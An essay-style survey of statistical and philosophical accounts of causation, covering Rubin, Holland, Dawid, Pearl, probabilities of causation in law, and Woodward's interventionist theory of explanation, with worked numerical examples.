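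Holland admits that many people balk at the motto, and his own examples give them some reason to. He objects to the claim that pupils' scholastic achievement affects which secondary school they choose, because he finds it hard to imagine achievement as a treatment. Yet coaching can raise a pupil's achievement, and she may then choose a different school. Holland could say that the coaching was the cause, but her parents may want to know whether it changed her choice by raising her achievement or by making her fond of her teacher. Their question is about mediators that may themselves be attributes.

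The history of research on smoking raises another difficulty for the view that attributes are never causes. In 1957 Fisher suggested that smokers and non-smokers might differ genetically, and that the difference might be connected with lung cancer. The natural reading is that certain genes cause both smoking and cancer. If genes are attributes and attributes are never causes, that hypothesis is neither true nor false, because it makes no causal claim. But scientists understood it well enough to argue against it, pointing out that cancer rates rose with the amount people smoked and were lower among those who had stopped.

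A defender of the motto can appeal to the words "in principle" and say that somebody could edit a gene. But the more interventions that phrase allows, the fewer causal claims the motto rules out, and the definition of an intervention that lets the moon's pull cause the tides is already very permissive. The motto seems more useful as a demand for precision than as a test of what is real. If someone says that a job applicant's sex affected an employer's decision, we can ask what change she has in mind. If she means a change to the name on the application, researchers can run the experiment by sending out identical applications under different names. The experiment shows how employers respond to the name, which is only part of how being a woman affects a career. Even Philip Dawid, a statistician whose own approach to causation starts from decisions and interventions, discusses how one might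 develop a "non-manipulative understanding of causality" in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2022).

### Dawid's case for doing without counterfactuals

Dawid's main disagreement with Rubin and Holland is about potential outcomes. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argued that they are unnecessary for predicting what a treatment will do, and can mislead. Nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome, so nobody can check a statistician's assumptions about it, even when the conclusions depend on them. But he accepted that counterfactuals are relevant to questions about what caused an outcome that has already occurred.

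*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates the alternative with the example of a headache. A woman is deciding whether to take two aspirins. She needs two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one if she takes them and one if she doesn't. She decides how bad each possible duration would be, works out the expected loss under each distribution, and picks the option with the smaller expected loss. She can estimate both distributions from a trial, as long as she is similar to the people in it. The average causal effect is the difference between the means of the two distributions.

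She is considering one future outcome under two possible decisions and never asks how long the same headache would have lasted under both, so no data are missing. Dawid (2020), in *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, concludes that the fundamental problem arises only for people who begin with potential outcomes.

The coaching example shows what worries him. Keep the same four scores in each column, but match them to pupils in the opposite order.

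| Pupil | Yt | Yc, as before | Effect | Yc, reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8 | 6 | +2 | 0 | +8 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | +2 | 2 | +4 |
| Cleo | 4 | 2 | +2 | 4 | 0 |
| Dev | 2 | 0 | +2 | 6 | −4 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | +2 | 3 | +2 |

In a large randomised trial of pupils like these, the coached group's scores would divide equally among 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the uncoached group's among 6, 4, 2 and 0. These results would be the same however each pupil's coached score is paired with their uncoached score, so the trial can't show whether coaching harms a quarter of the pupils or none of them.

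Dawid gives the general formula for a model in which both columns have the same variance, σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). The variance of the individual effects is 2(1 − ρ)σ², where ρ is the correlation between Yt and Yc. Here σ² is 5. When ρ is 1, as in the original order, the effects don't vary, and when ρ is −1, as in the reversed order, their variance is 20. Estimating ρ would require both scores for the same pupils.

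Dawid calls conclusions that don't depend on ρ "sheep" and those that do "goats". The average effect is a sheep, and the share of pupils whom the coaching harms is a goat. A statistician who writes down a complete model of potential outcomes has to choose a value of ρ. The model then gives an answer about harm, and she may not notice that an equally well-supported model would give a different one. Last year's marks might help her reject some of the possible pairings, but the data still can't determine the pairing among pupils with the same marks.

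### Replies to Dawid

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop structural equations as a tool for causal reasoning, replied to Dawid in the same journal. In *Comment*, he argues that counterfactuals are as testable as ordinary scientific laws. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different. Nobody can pass two currents through the resistor at once, but physicists can test the law by trying different currents at different times. Pearl thinks doctors could test claims about aspirin similarly, by following people through many headaches and checking whether those it seemed to help before are more likely than average to benefit again.

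This works only if a person stays much the same from one headache to the next, an assumption Holland calls temporal stability. Pearl considers it testable in principle. It may be reasonable for headaches, but not for a treatment that cures people permanently or kills them.

Pearl also argues, against Dawid, that a conclusion about counterfactuals can harmlessly rest on a bad assumption if it has no practical consequences. If it does have consequences, he says, people can test the assumption by seeing how things turn out. But the consequences don't always provide such a test. A court that blames a drug for a death may make the manufacturer pay millions, and later events may never show whether the patient would have lived without the drug.

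He has a better answer to the complaint that potential outcomes are fatalistic, as if each person were doomed to react in a fixed way. He agrees that this sounds horrid if u stands for a person. But u can stand for everything that might affect the reaction, including things that happen after the treatment, and then a fixed response is no odder than in any other deterministic model. He adds that statisticians could have derived the main results of the previous two decades without counterfactuals, but didn't. He compares Dawid to the Babylonian astronomers, who predicted the sky more accurately than the Greeks, but the Greeks, with their wild stories about what lay behind the stars, went on to measure the earth.

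In a comment published alongside Pearl's, James Robins and Sander Greenland objected that Dawid had considered only randomised experiments in which everyone takes their assigned treatment. Dawid later extended his approach to studies without randomisation and to series of treatments. The approach never became popular, and Dawid (2022), replying to another critic, says that advocating it for more than 20 years has had disappointingly little effect.

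Some who use potential outcomes nevertheless share his worry. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, keep potential outcomes but reject the common assumption that the error terms in Pearl's equations are independent. They argue that no experiment can test this assumption and that most purposes don't require it. Their position looks sensible, since a statistician can use Yt and Yc to state questions clearly and still refuse to answer those that depend on ρ.

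Dawid's approach also needs untested assumptions. The woman with the headache has to assume that she resembles the people in the trial, and she can't check every way she might differ from them. If doctors rather than a lottery decided who got the aspirin, she must also assume that they didn't reserve it for people with the worst headaches. Holland had already concluded in 1986 that causal inference is possible, and that "what is impossible is causal inference without making untested assumptions". He valued Rubin's model because it makes people state their assumptions, so they can look for ways to test at least some of them.

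## From average effects to the cause of one outcome

Holland also concluded from Rubin's model that a theory of causation should start with the effects of causes rather than the cause of a given effect, where philosophers had usually started. Once researchers name a unit, an outcome and two treatments, they can define an effect precisely, even if it is hard to measure. But he argued that "the cause" of an outcome changes whenever people learn more. Bacteria seem to cause a disease until scientists find that toxins from the bacteria do the damage. Then certain chemical reactions turn out to be the real causes, and so on without end. Holland still thought looking for causes was worthwhile scientific work, and objected only to basing a theory of causation on it.

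In Holland's example, the bacteria still count as a cause after the toxin is discovered, since the patient would have stayed well without them. In Lewis's terms, the bacteria, the toxins and the reactions all belong to one causal history, and only people's choice of which part to call *the* cause changes. Holland's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust questions about the single cause of an outcome, but someone can still ask whether a particular infection was one of the causes of a particular illness.

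### "Why" questions and faults in a model

Gelman and Imbens (2013), in *Why ask Why?*, agree that statisticians can't estimate the answer to a "why" question, but think such questions are still useful. They call "What would happen if we did X?" a forward causal question and "Why did Y happen?" a reverse one. They argue that a reverse question generally has no well-defined answer, even with all possible data. People ask reverse questions when they notice something their current model of the world doesn't predict.

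Suppose a map shows surprisingly many cancers in one small town. Someone who asks why may learn that the water contains a carcinogen, or that the townspeople have an unusual genetic background. She may also learn that there is nothing to explain, because a few of the thousands of towns on the map were bound to have high counts by chance. In asking why, she points out only that the count doesn't fit a model in which location makes no difference. Researchers then improve the model by adding a variable, such as water quality, and ask a forward question about it: how many people would get cancer if the water were clean?

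The model is often implicit. People who ask why members of the US Congress raise more campaign money than their challengers are comparing the figures with a model in which all candidates raise the same amount. If the gap remains after researchers allow for the candidates' experience, they need another explanation. There may also be more than one good answer. Taller people earn more, and one researcher might explain this by childhood nutrition and another by adult health. Gelman and Imbens say that both could be right and the more useful answer depends on the context.

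Research often does go this way, but a question can have several right answers and still be well defined. "Name a prime number above ten" has infinitely many. On Lewis's view, both researchers give true information about the causal history of people's wages. Gelman and Imbens are more convincing when they say that no statistical method can produce such answers by itself, because somebody has to think of nutrition before anyone can estimate its effect.

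Some questions about the past already name the candidate cause. Ann's parents' question about the medicine, for example, specifies the unit, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. Gelman and Imbens count such questions as forward ones because they concern the effect of a defined treatment. That fits the definition, but an average effect doesn't answer the parents' question, so Dawid and colleagues treat such questions as a separate problem.

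Even then, somebody has to choose the comparison. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* describes lawsuits in which governments sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. A company could argue that smokers die early and so save the health services money. Courts have usually refused to admit this defence, and instead compare what happened with an imaginary world in which everyone lives exactly as long but is healthier because they smoke less. The judges chose that comparison as a matter of policy, because data could not settle which comparison to use.

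### The probability of causation

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the exposure. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) gives the example of Anders, who developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a vaccination. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Anders without the vaccine, so the best a statistician can offer is a probability. The probability of causation, PC, is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both did occur:

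PC = Pr(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Here X is 1 if the person was exposed, Y is 1 if the outcome occurred, and Y₀ is the outcome the same person would have had without the exposure. Pearl calls this quantity the probability of necessity. In Ann's case, the exposure is the medicine and the outcome is good health.

There are four kinds of children, depending on how each would do with the medicine and without it. The trial shows that two thirds are healthy with it, so the children it helps and those who are healthy either way add up to 2/3. One third are healthy without it, so the children it harms and those who are healthy either way add up to 1/3. Subtracting the second total from the first gives:

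Helped − Harmed = 1/3

Ann took the medicine and is healthy, so either it helped her or she would have been healthy without it. Her PC is therefore the share of children the medicine helps divided by 2/3, the share who are healthy with it. The share it helps is at least 1/3, because it equals the average effect of 1/3 plus the share it harms. It is at most 2/3, because every child it helps is healthy with it. PC is therefore between 0.5 and 1. It is 0.5 if the medicine harms no one, and 1 if the medicine helps every child who is healthy with it.

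| Kind of child | With the medicine | Without it | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | Healthy | Ill | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Harmed | Ill | Healthy | 0 | 1/3 |
| Healthy either way | Healthy | Healthy | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ill either way | Ill | Ill | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ann's PC | | | 0.5 | 1 |

The parasite equations describe a population like A, where the medicine helps some children and harms nobody. In population B, it cures every child who would have been ill without it and sickens every child who would have been well. A trial would produce the same results in both populations.

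The same reasoning works for other rates. Write p₁ for the share of people who have the outcome with the exposure and p₀ for the share who have it without. Their ratio, p₁/p₀, is the relative risk, RR. When RR is above 1:

1 − 1/RR ≤ PC ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − p₀)/p₁

Ann's relative risk is 2, so the lower limit is 1 − 1/2. The upper limit holds because an exposure can produce the outcome only in people who wouldn't otherwise have had it.

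Even this range holds only if Ann resembles the children in the trial and her taking the medicine gives no evidence about how she would have done without it.

### Information that narrows the range

In Population B, the medicine changes every child's health. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, point out that only extreme populations like this reach the limits of such ranges. They suggest assuming that the two potential outcomes are not negatively correlated, because sturdy people tend to do well with or without treatment. If the outcomes were uncorrelated across children like Ann, the medicine would harm 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of them and help 4/9, which makes her PC 2/3. A positive correlation would make it lower, so the range shrinks to between 1/2 and 2/3. The stronger assumption that the medicine never harms anyone makes her PC exactly 1/2. The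 trial can't confirm either assumption.

Other information can raise the estimate. Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, imagine an Ann who took a drug and died. In a trial of the drug, 30% of those who took it died, compared with 12% of the others, so the probability that it killed her is between 0.6 and 1. Now suppose that half of all people have a certain trait. Of those with the trait, 60% die if they take the drug and none die otherwise. Of those without it, none die if they take the drug and 24% die otherwise. The overall rates are still 30% and 12%. Since Ann died after taking the drug, she must have had the trait, even though nobody tested her for it. People with the trait don't die unless they take the drug, so her PC is 1.

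Records of what people choose for themselves can also settle the question. In another version of the example, half the population chooses to take the drug, and 18% of them die, compared with 24% of those who decline it. The trial shows that 12% of the whole population would die if nobody took the drug. The deaths among those who declined it already make up that 12%, since they are 24% of half the population. So nobody who took the drug would have died without it, and it caused every death among them, even though their lower death rate makes it look protective.

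### Following the steps in between

Political scientists who study single events often use process tracing, which means checking each step between a suspected cause and its outcome. If a campaign against corruption is supposed to have changed how politicians behave, researchers check whether voters received the message, understood it, believed it and acted on it. Some optimists think that if researchers observe enough steps, they will eventually be able to see the causal process.

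Dawid and colleagues worked out how much such evidence could show under ideal conditions. They assumed that each step is a yes-or-no variable, that experiments have established how strongly each step affects the next, that the cause works only through these steps, and that no outside factor disturbs more than one of them. The first variable then affects the last only if every step affects the next, so the probability that the cause produced the outcome is the product of the probabilities that each observed step produced the next.

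Suppose the medicine works through a chain of similar steps, and every step turned out positive for Ann. The upper limit on her PC remains 1, but the lower limit rises from 0.5 to 0.54 with two steps and to 0.57 with ten. The lower limit never goes above 0.58, however many steps there are.

The limit is so low because a step can turn out positive without the previous step having caused it. In the least favourable case, the medicine helps one third of the children, and another third are healthy for other reasons. For some of this second group, a step failed but a later one turned out positive anyway. If every step was positive for Ann, she isn't one of these children. But she could be one of the others in the second group, for whom every step was positive and at least one would have been positive anyway. As the number of steps grows, the share of treated children for whom every step was positive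 falls only from about 67% to about 58%. The third whom the medicine helped make up about 58% of that group.

Observing the right intermediate step can reduce the range to a single value. Suppose the researchers randomised the prescription instead of the medicine. Half the children with a prescription take the medicine, and nobody can get it without one. Everyone who takes it is healthy, and so are one third of those who don't. Overall, two thirds of children with a prescription and one third of those without are healthy, the same rates as before. If Ann had a prescription, took the medicine and is healthy, the prescription certainly caused her to take it. The medicine then caused her health unless she is one of the third who would have been healthy anyway. Her PC is therefore 1 × 2/3 = 2/3.

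No chain with these overall rates can guarantee a higher figure. Evidence about the steps shows what happened after Ann got the prescription, but under the assumptions it can't rule out that she would have been healthy without one, as a third of children are.

Now suppose that Ann is healthy but her bottle of medicine is unopened. The prescription could help her only by getting her to take the medicine, so it didn't cause her recovery, and her PC is 0. Finding one broken link is enough to rule out the prescription as the cause, but finding one intact link leaves the others in doubt. Negative evidence isn't always this decisive. If some children became healthy because they avoided the medicine, the prescription might have helped Ann by leading her to leave the bottle unopened.

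Where investigators look also matters. Dawid and colleagues imagine 121 dominoes in a row, where the fall of each raises the next one's chance of falling from 0.005 to 0.995. Somebody knocked over the first, and the last is down too. The probability that the first brought down the last is at least 0.461, which isn't enough for a court that requires more than half. Finding that the second domino fell raises this lower limit only to 0.463, because its fall was expected. Finding that the middle one fell raises it to 0.501. If either had been standing, the lower limit would have dropped to 0.

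Knowing how the steps usually work, without observing any of them in the case at hand, can reduce the upper limit but can't raise the lower one. In one version of the fatal drug example, this knowledge narrows the range from 0.6–1 to 0.6–0.76. Dawid and colleagues conclude that learning the conditions under which a treatment works usually helps more. In the parasite example, a test before treatment showing that Ann had the parasite would settle her case. We would learn much less from a test afterwards showing that she was free of it, because children who never caught it are also free of it.

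### The doubling rule in court

Epidemiologists mostly study general causation, meaning whether an exposure can cause a disease. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, distinguishes this from specific causation, which is whether the exposure caused one person's disease. In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the disease, meaning that the probability of causation (PC) is above 50%. Since PC is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, a relative risk above 2 is enough.

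The 1994 edition of the judges' manual gave 2.0 as the threshold, in a passage quoted on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law. Defence lawyers soon began arguing that plaintiffs had to meet it. According to *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025), in 2004 a federal court in California required women who blamed silicone breast implants for their illnesses to show a "doubling of the risk".

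The rule is right that a relative risk above 2 makes causation more likely than not, as long as the figure measures a causal effect and applies to the plaintiff, but these conditions are hard to meet. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* discusses benfluorex, a diabetes drug that the French authorities withdrew after researchers linked it to heart valve disease. In a study of more than a million diabetic patients, those who took the drug were 3.1 times as likely as the others to go to hospital with the disease. If that ratio were the drug's causal effect on a particular patient's risk, the probability that it caused her illness would be at least 1 − 1/3.1, or 68%. But the study made only crude adjustments for other differences between the patients, so a court couldn't simply rely on this figure.

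A relative risk below 2 means only that the lower limit on the probability that the exposure was the cause is below 50%. People are wrong to treat it as proof that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. Suppose that, in every 100 people, a chemical gives 18 a disease they would otherwise have avoided, protects 8 who would otherwise have got it, and makes no difference to 12 who get it either way. Then 30 get the disease with exposure and 20 without, so the relative risk is only 1.5. But the chemical caused 18 of the 30 cases among exposed people, or 60%. The rule works in both directions only if the chemical never protects anyone. A court may still reject a claim based on a relative risk of 1.5, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. But an expert who testifies that the chemical probably didn't cause her disease claims more than the figure shows.

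Exposures that make a disease start earlier create another difficulty. Suppose the same number of people would fall ill each year for ten years, and a chemical makes each of them fall ill a year sooner. In most years, about as many people fall ill with the chemical as without it, even though it made every exposed patient ill a year early. Later contributors to the judges' manual used such cases to question the doubling rule. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for particular periods after the first exposure. Those calculations would reveal the extra cases in the first year of this example, but not the chemical's role in most of the later cases.

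PC also doesn't show how to divide blame between causes. If a worker's lung cancer required both asbestos and smoking, the PC is 1 for each, so a court can't use the two figures as shares of the damages. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) proposes a method for estimating the probability that a disease resulted from the two exposures combined and the probability that it resulted from one alone.

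### Outcomes that come in degrees

Most of this work treats exposure and outcome as yes-or-no, but a patient may get one of several doses and recover partly. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proved a single formula for the limits with any number of separate treatments and outcomes. The limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them using the same data without further assumptions. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) showed that information about intermediate steps and people's characteristics can narrow them in these cases too.

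*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to outcomes on a continuous scale, such as weight, by using two thresholds. One example is the probability that a baby who weighed at least 3,000 grams, and whose mother didn't smoke, would have weighed less than 2,500 grams if she had smoked. Using records of 4,642 births in Pennsylvania, the paper estimates that this probability is between 6.3% and 14.3% on average. For drinking alcohol, the range is 1.5% to 4.5%. These estimates assume that mothers who smoked or drank were comparable to those who didn't, after adjusting for recorded differences such as age and education.

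In Ann's case, assuming that the medicine never harms anyone gives a single value. The corresponding assumption here, that smoking never makes a baby heavier, only lowers the upper limit from 14.3% to 8.8%. Under this assumption, a baby who weighed 3,100 grams would have weighed no more than that if the mother had smoked, but might have weighed either 2,400 grams or 2,800. If the researchers used the same threshold for both weights, there would be no gap between thresholds, and the assumption would again give a single value.

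## Explanation as showing what the outcome depends on

Woodward (2000) develops his version of the difference-making account in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. If he is right, an experiment that measures how an outcome responds to a change explains something even if nobody knows the system's internal mechanism.

### When a change counts as an intervention

Suppose a gardener wants to find out whether water makes her plants grow taller. She can't learn this by watering them in just any way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation and manipulability gives four conditions for an intervention, which for the gardener come to this:

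- The intervention alone sets how much water a plant gets. Rain would break this condition.
- It doesn't affect the plant's height except through the amount of water. A high-pressure hose that damages the plant would break it.
- Nothing that leads her to intervene affects height by another route. She would break this condition by giving extra water to the plants in the sunniest spots.
- It leaves the other causes of height as they were, apart from any that the water itself changes. She would break it if the plants she watered also happened to get more fertiliser.

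Moving a barometer's needle by hand can also break the third condition if the experimenter watches the weather while choosing the reading. Woodward avoids this by using a random number generator to choose the reading.

In the simplest case, according to *Mechanisms revisited* (Woodward, 2011), X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of its values. One such intervention is enough, even if it works only in some circumstances. On this definition, a gardener who forgets to water her flowers causes their death, although no physical process runs from her to them. Conversely, when a player chalks a cue and pots a ball, some of the chalk travels with the impact to the ball, but it doesn't cause the ball to drop, because the ball would have dropped without it.

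The definition is circular in one respect, because the conditions on an intervention are causal. Woodward accepts this and doesn't try to define causation in non-causal terms. But none of the conditions is about whether X causes Y, so an experimenter can check them without already knowing whether it does.

### Answering "what if" questions

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give causal explanations a standard form. An explanation states the actual values of some causes and a general relation between those causes and the outcome, and the outcome's value follows. Their example is a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser. With invented figures, the relation might be:

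Height in centimetres = 2 × litres of water + 3 × grams of fertiliser + 10

A plant that got 10 litres of water and 5 grams of fertiliser would be 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 centimetres tall. Hempel also thought that explanations were deductions, but Hitchcock and Woodward add that the relation must correctly predict how the outcome would have differed under at least some interventions on the causes. The equation predicts that the plant would have been 49 centimetres tall with 12 litres of water, and 30 without fertiliser. If these predictions are roughly right, the equation explains the plant's height. It doesn't have to be a law, and it can be wrong about other plants.

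This requirement rules out the standard counterexamples to Hempel's model. John Jones would not have become pregnant if he had stopped taking birth-control pills, so the pills don't explain why he didn't. Shining a lamp on a flagpole's shadow would shorten the shadow but not the pole, so the shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height. Woodward's own example of an accidental truth is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. Putting a penny in the pocket wouldn't have turned it into a dime, so being in the pocket doesn't explain why a coin was a dime.

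### Invariance and depth

A relation is invariant under a change if it still holds after the change. For example, the pull of a spring is proportional to how far someone stretches it, but too much stretching breaks the spring, so the relation is invariant under small stretches but not large ones.

The generalisation about Clinton's coins would also hold under many changes, such as a new leader in China or a different position for Mars, because any truth holds under changes to things that have nothing to do with it. Woodward therefore counts a relation as explanatory only if it holds under some interventions on the variables in the relation itself. Explanations that meet this condition differ in depth, and with deeper ones we can answer more questions about what would have happened otherwise.

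Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one relation can be more invariant than another. The most basic is to include as a variable something that the other relation holds constant. By Galileo's law of free fall, the distance an object falls in metres is 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds, so an object dropped from 44.1 metres lands after three seconds. The law holds the Earth's mass and radius constant. Newton's laws include both as variables, so a physicist can use them to calculate that the same fall on Mars would take nearly five seconds. They also explain why Galileo's law holds on Earth by showing that a different mass or radius would have led to a different law.

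A relation can also depend too much on how someone changes a variable. The gardener's equation uses the total amount of water, but pouring it all on the last day of the growing season wouldn't make the plant much taller. An equation with a separate variable for each week's water would do better.

Hitchcock and Woodward also want a relation to hold for values close to the actual ones. They construct a rigged version of Galileo's law that is correct at a few chosen heights and wrong everywhere between them. They compare this law to a stopped watch, which shows the right time twice a day, and conclude that the law explains nothing.

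A relation doesn't become deeper by applying to more kinds of things. Suppose one neural circuit occurs in both snails and people, and another in only one species of snail. The description of the first circuit applies to more animals, but it may not answer more questions about how that circuit would behave if something changed it.

A deeper explanation can be less accurate. A physiological theory of plant growth would be deeper than the gardener's equation because it would cover many more conditions. But it might predict the height of her plants less accurately than an equation fitted to measurements of them.

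### The argument that an effect explains

Woodward's theory supports a simple argument that a trial can explain its outcome:

1. A relation helps to explain an outcome if it correctly gives the difference that some intervention on a cause would make to that outcome.
2. A causal effect is the difference between the outcomes of two such interventions.
3. A well-run randomised trial estimates the average of this difference among the people in it.
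4. So the trial's result helps to explain why the outcome is as common as it is among those who got the treatment.

In the trial of Ann's medicine, the relation is that the share of healthy children equals 1/3 + 1/3 × Taken. The argument includes nothing about parasites or anything else inside a child.

The second premise is close to a definition. According to the encyclopedia, Woodward's natural way of defining an effect is essentially the one Rubin used in 1974. The third premise relies on the usual assumptions about trials, including that one child's treatment doesn't affect another child's health. People who think explanation requires a mechanism will reject the first premise. But they would then have to say that smoking explained nothing about lung cancer rates until scientists knew how smoke damages cells, which is hard to believe.

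The argument seems sound, but its conclusion applies only to the share of treated children who are healthy, not to Ann's own case, and it leaves open how good the explanation is.

### How little one average effect answers

By Woodward's own standard, the trial's explanation isn't very good. He and Hitchcock call the plant equation "explanatory, but only minimally so", even though it has two causes that can each take many values. The trial has one cause with two values, so we can use its result to answer only one question about what would have happened otherwise: how many of the treated children would have been healthy if none of them had taken the medicine.

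Hitchcock and Woodward make a similar complaint about Lewis's theory of explanation. If a physicist says only that the charge on a wire caused the electric field nearby, we learn that the field would have been different without that exact charge. Coulomb's law, by contrast, gives the field for any amount of charge. An average effect is better than the bare causal claim because it includes the size of the difference, but it still covers only one comparison.

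Suppose the children in the trial took either 400 milligrams or nothing. The result is equally consistent with a medicine whose benefit rises steadily with the dose, one that does nothing below 300 milligrams, and one that works better at 200 milligrams than at 400. The trial gives no information about the doses in between, whereas the rigged version of Galileo's law is wrong about intermediate values.

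The result is also specific to one population. If the parasite equations are right, the average effect was one third because a third of the children had the parasite and no other illness. In a district where only a tenth of the children are like this, the effect would be one tenth, and where nobody has the parasite it would be zero. Someone who knows the equations can work out the effect in any district from how common the parasite and the other illnesses are, but nobody can tell from the average effect alone when it will change.

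A single trial also doesn't show how far the relation is invariant. The effect might disappear if the tablets were a year old or if the children took them with milk. More trials, with other doses and in other places, could test this without anyone studying what happens inside a child. One estimate is shallow, which is a reason to seek more information about what health depends on, and trials can provide some of that information. Woodward thinks people who ask for a mechanism often want, at least in part, this kind of detail.

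The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal explanation reports an objection by Franklin-Hall and Weslake that Woodward's standard would always favour the most detailed explanation, because that explanation answers the most questions. In a reply he developed later, Woodward argues that large-scale facts can make the details nearly irrelevant. Once we know a gas's temperature and volume, for example, learning the speed of each molecule adds almost nothing to an explanation of its pressure. This seems right for gases, but the reply works only when the details don't matter, and measuring an effect from outside doesn't show whether they do.

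### A backup that takes over

Woodward's paper of 2000 deliberately left out cases in which one cause stands ready to replace another. Imagine a water tank with a main pump and a backup pump. The main pump runs when the switch is on, and the backup runs when the switch is on but the main pump isn't running. Write X for the switch, M for the main pump, B for the backup and Y for water reaching the tank:

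- M = X
- B = X and not M
- Y = M or B

The first column of the table shows what happens when someone turns the switch on, and the other columns show three interventions.

| | As it happened | M set to 0 | M set to 0, B held at 0 | X set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (switch) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M (main pump) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (backup pump) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y (water) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The main pump moved all the water. But if somebody had disabled it, the backup would have started and the tank would have filled anyway. So the main pump has zero effect on the water every time the switch is on, whereas the gambler's choice of heads or tails had zero effect only on average.

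The main pump still counts as a cause of water flow in Woodward's general sense because, with the switch off, forcing the pump to run would fill the tank. But the simple test fails to show that the main pump caused the water to flow on this occasion.

A defender of the difference-making account could accept this and say that the switch, rather than the main pump, explains why there was any water in the tank. That is a reasonable answer for someone who asks only whether the tank would fill, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know which pump filled it, perhaps because the water has oil in it.

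Lewis dealt with some of these cases by counting a chain of dependences as causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with two assassins. A shoots a dictator, and B, who would otherwise have fired, sees A pull the trigger and holds back. The death doesn't depend on A's action, but it does depend on A's bullet being in mid-air, since by then B has already decided not to fire. The bullet being there depends on A's action, so on Lewis's account A is a cause of the death.

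The same method works for the pumps if we add the water in the main pump's pipe as a step. It fails when the backup cause is already under way. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. If her rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. The breaking therefore doesn't depend on her rock, and the chain has no link between them.

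### Holding the backup still

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular outcome, in 2001 and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample. They tested whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause while certain other variables stay fixed. The first two versions allowed the tester to give those variables values they never had, such as by supposing that Billy didn't throw. That makes Suzy's throw a cause, but supposing that Suzy didn't throw makes Billy's throw a cause too, so the definition needed further restrictions.

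A simpler version appeared in Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There are some variables (possibly none) such that, if they had kept their actual values and the event had been different, the outcome would not have occurred.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions. This prevents "she dropped a lit cigarette and sneezed" from being the cause of a fire.

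If no variables need to stay fixed, the second condition is the "but for" test that courts use. To test the main pump, we hold the backup at its actual value, off. Disabling the main pump then leaves the tank empty (see the table's third column), so the main pump is an actual cause. The two earlier versions give the same result.

A model with only the two throws and the bottle treats Suzy and Billy alike, so Halpern and Pearl add variables for whether each rock hit. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Holding actual facts fixed can't make the bottle's fate depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock would have broken it anyway.

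This repair requires knowing a good deal about the inside of the system. To apply it to the pumps, we have to know that there is a backup, that it was off, and that the tank would stay empty with both pumps off. Disabling the main pump doesn't show any of this. If the main pump had been a motor with no pipe attached, and another pump had been filling the tank all along, disabling the motor would also have made no difference.

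The verdict can even change when someone simplifies the equations. We can remove B by putting its equation into the equation for Y:

- M = X
- Y = M or X

This shorter model makes the same prediction about the water as before for every combination of settings of the switch and the main pump. But it no longer includes the backup, so the backup can't be held fixed. With the switch on, the tank fills whatever happens to the main pump, so the main pump is no longer an actual cause by the 2015 definition. Two models can therefore predict the same results for every experiment on X and M but imply different causes for the tank filling.

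Geneticists face the same problem when one group of genes takes over from another, and something similar happens in some neural networks. Suppose the first group produces a trait, and the second becomes active only if the first stops working. The encyclopedia's entry on causation and manipulability describes a two-step test. A geneticist first keeps the second group inactive and switches the first on and off to see whether the trait changes. Then she inactivates the first group and varies the second. She needs access to both groups and has to suspect that the second might be a backup.

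Woodward's theory can accommodate all this, because the test uses only interventions, though on combinations of variables. A defender can therefore say that the backup is one more thing the outcome depends on, and that nobody needs to know what the pumps are made of. This is a fair reply to someone who wants a complete description of the machinery. But the defender must then give up the idea that the effect of one variable on another is enough, because the variables that matter most may be ones the experimenter hasn't thought of.

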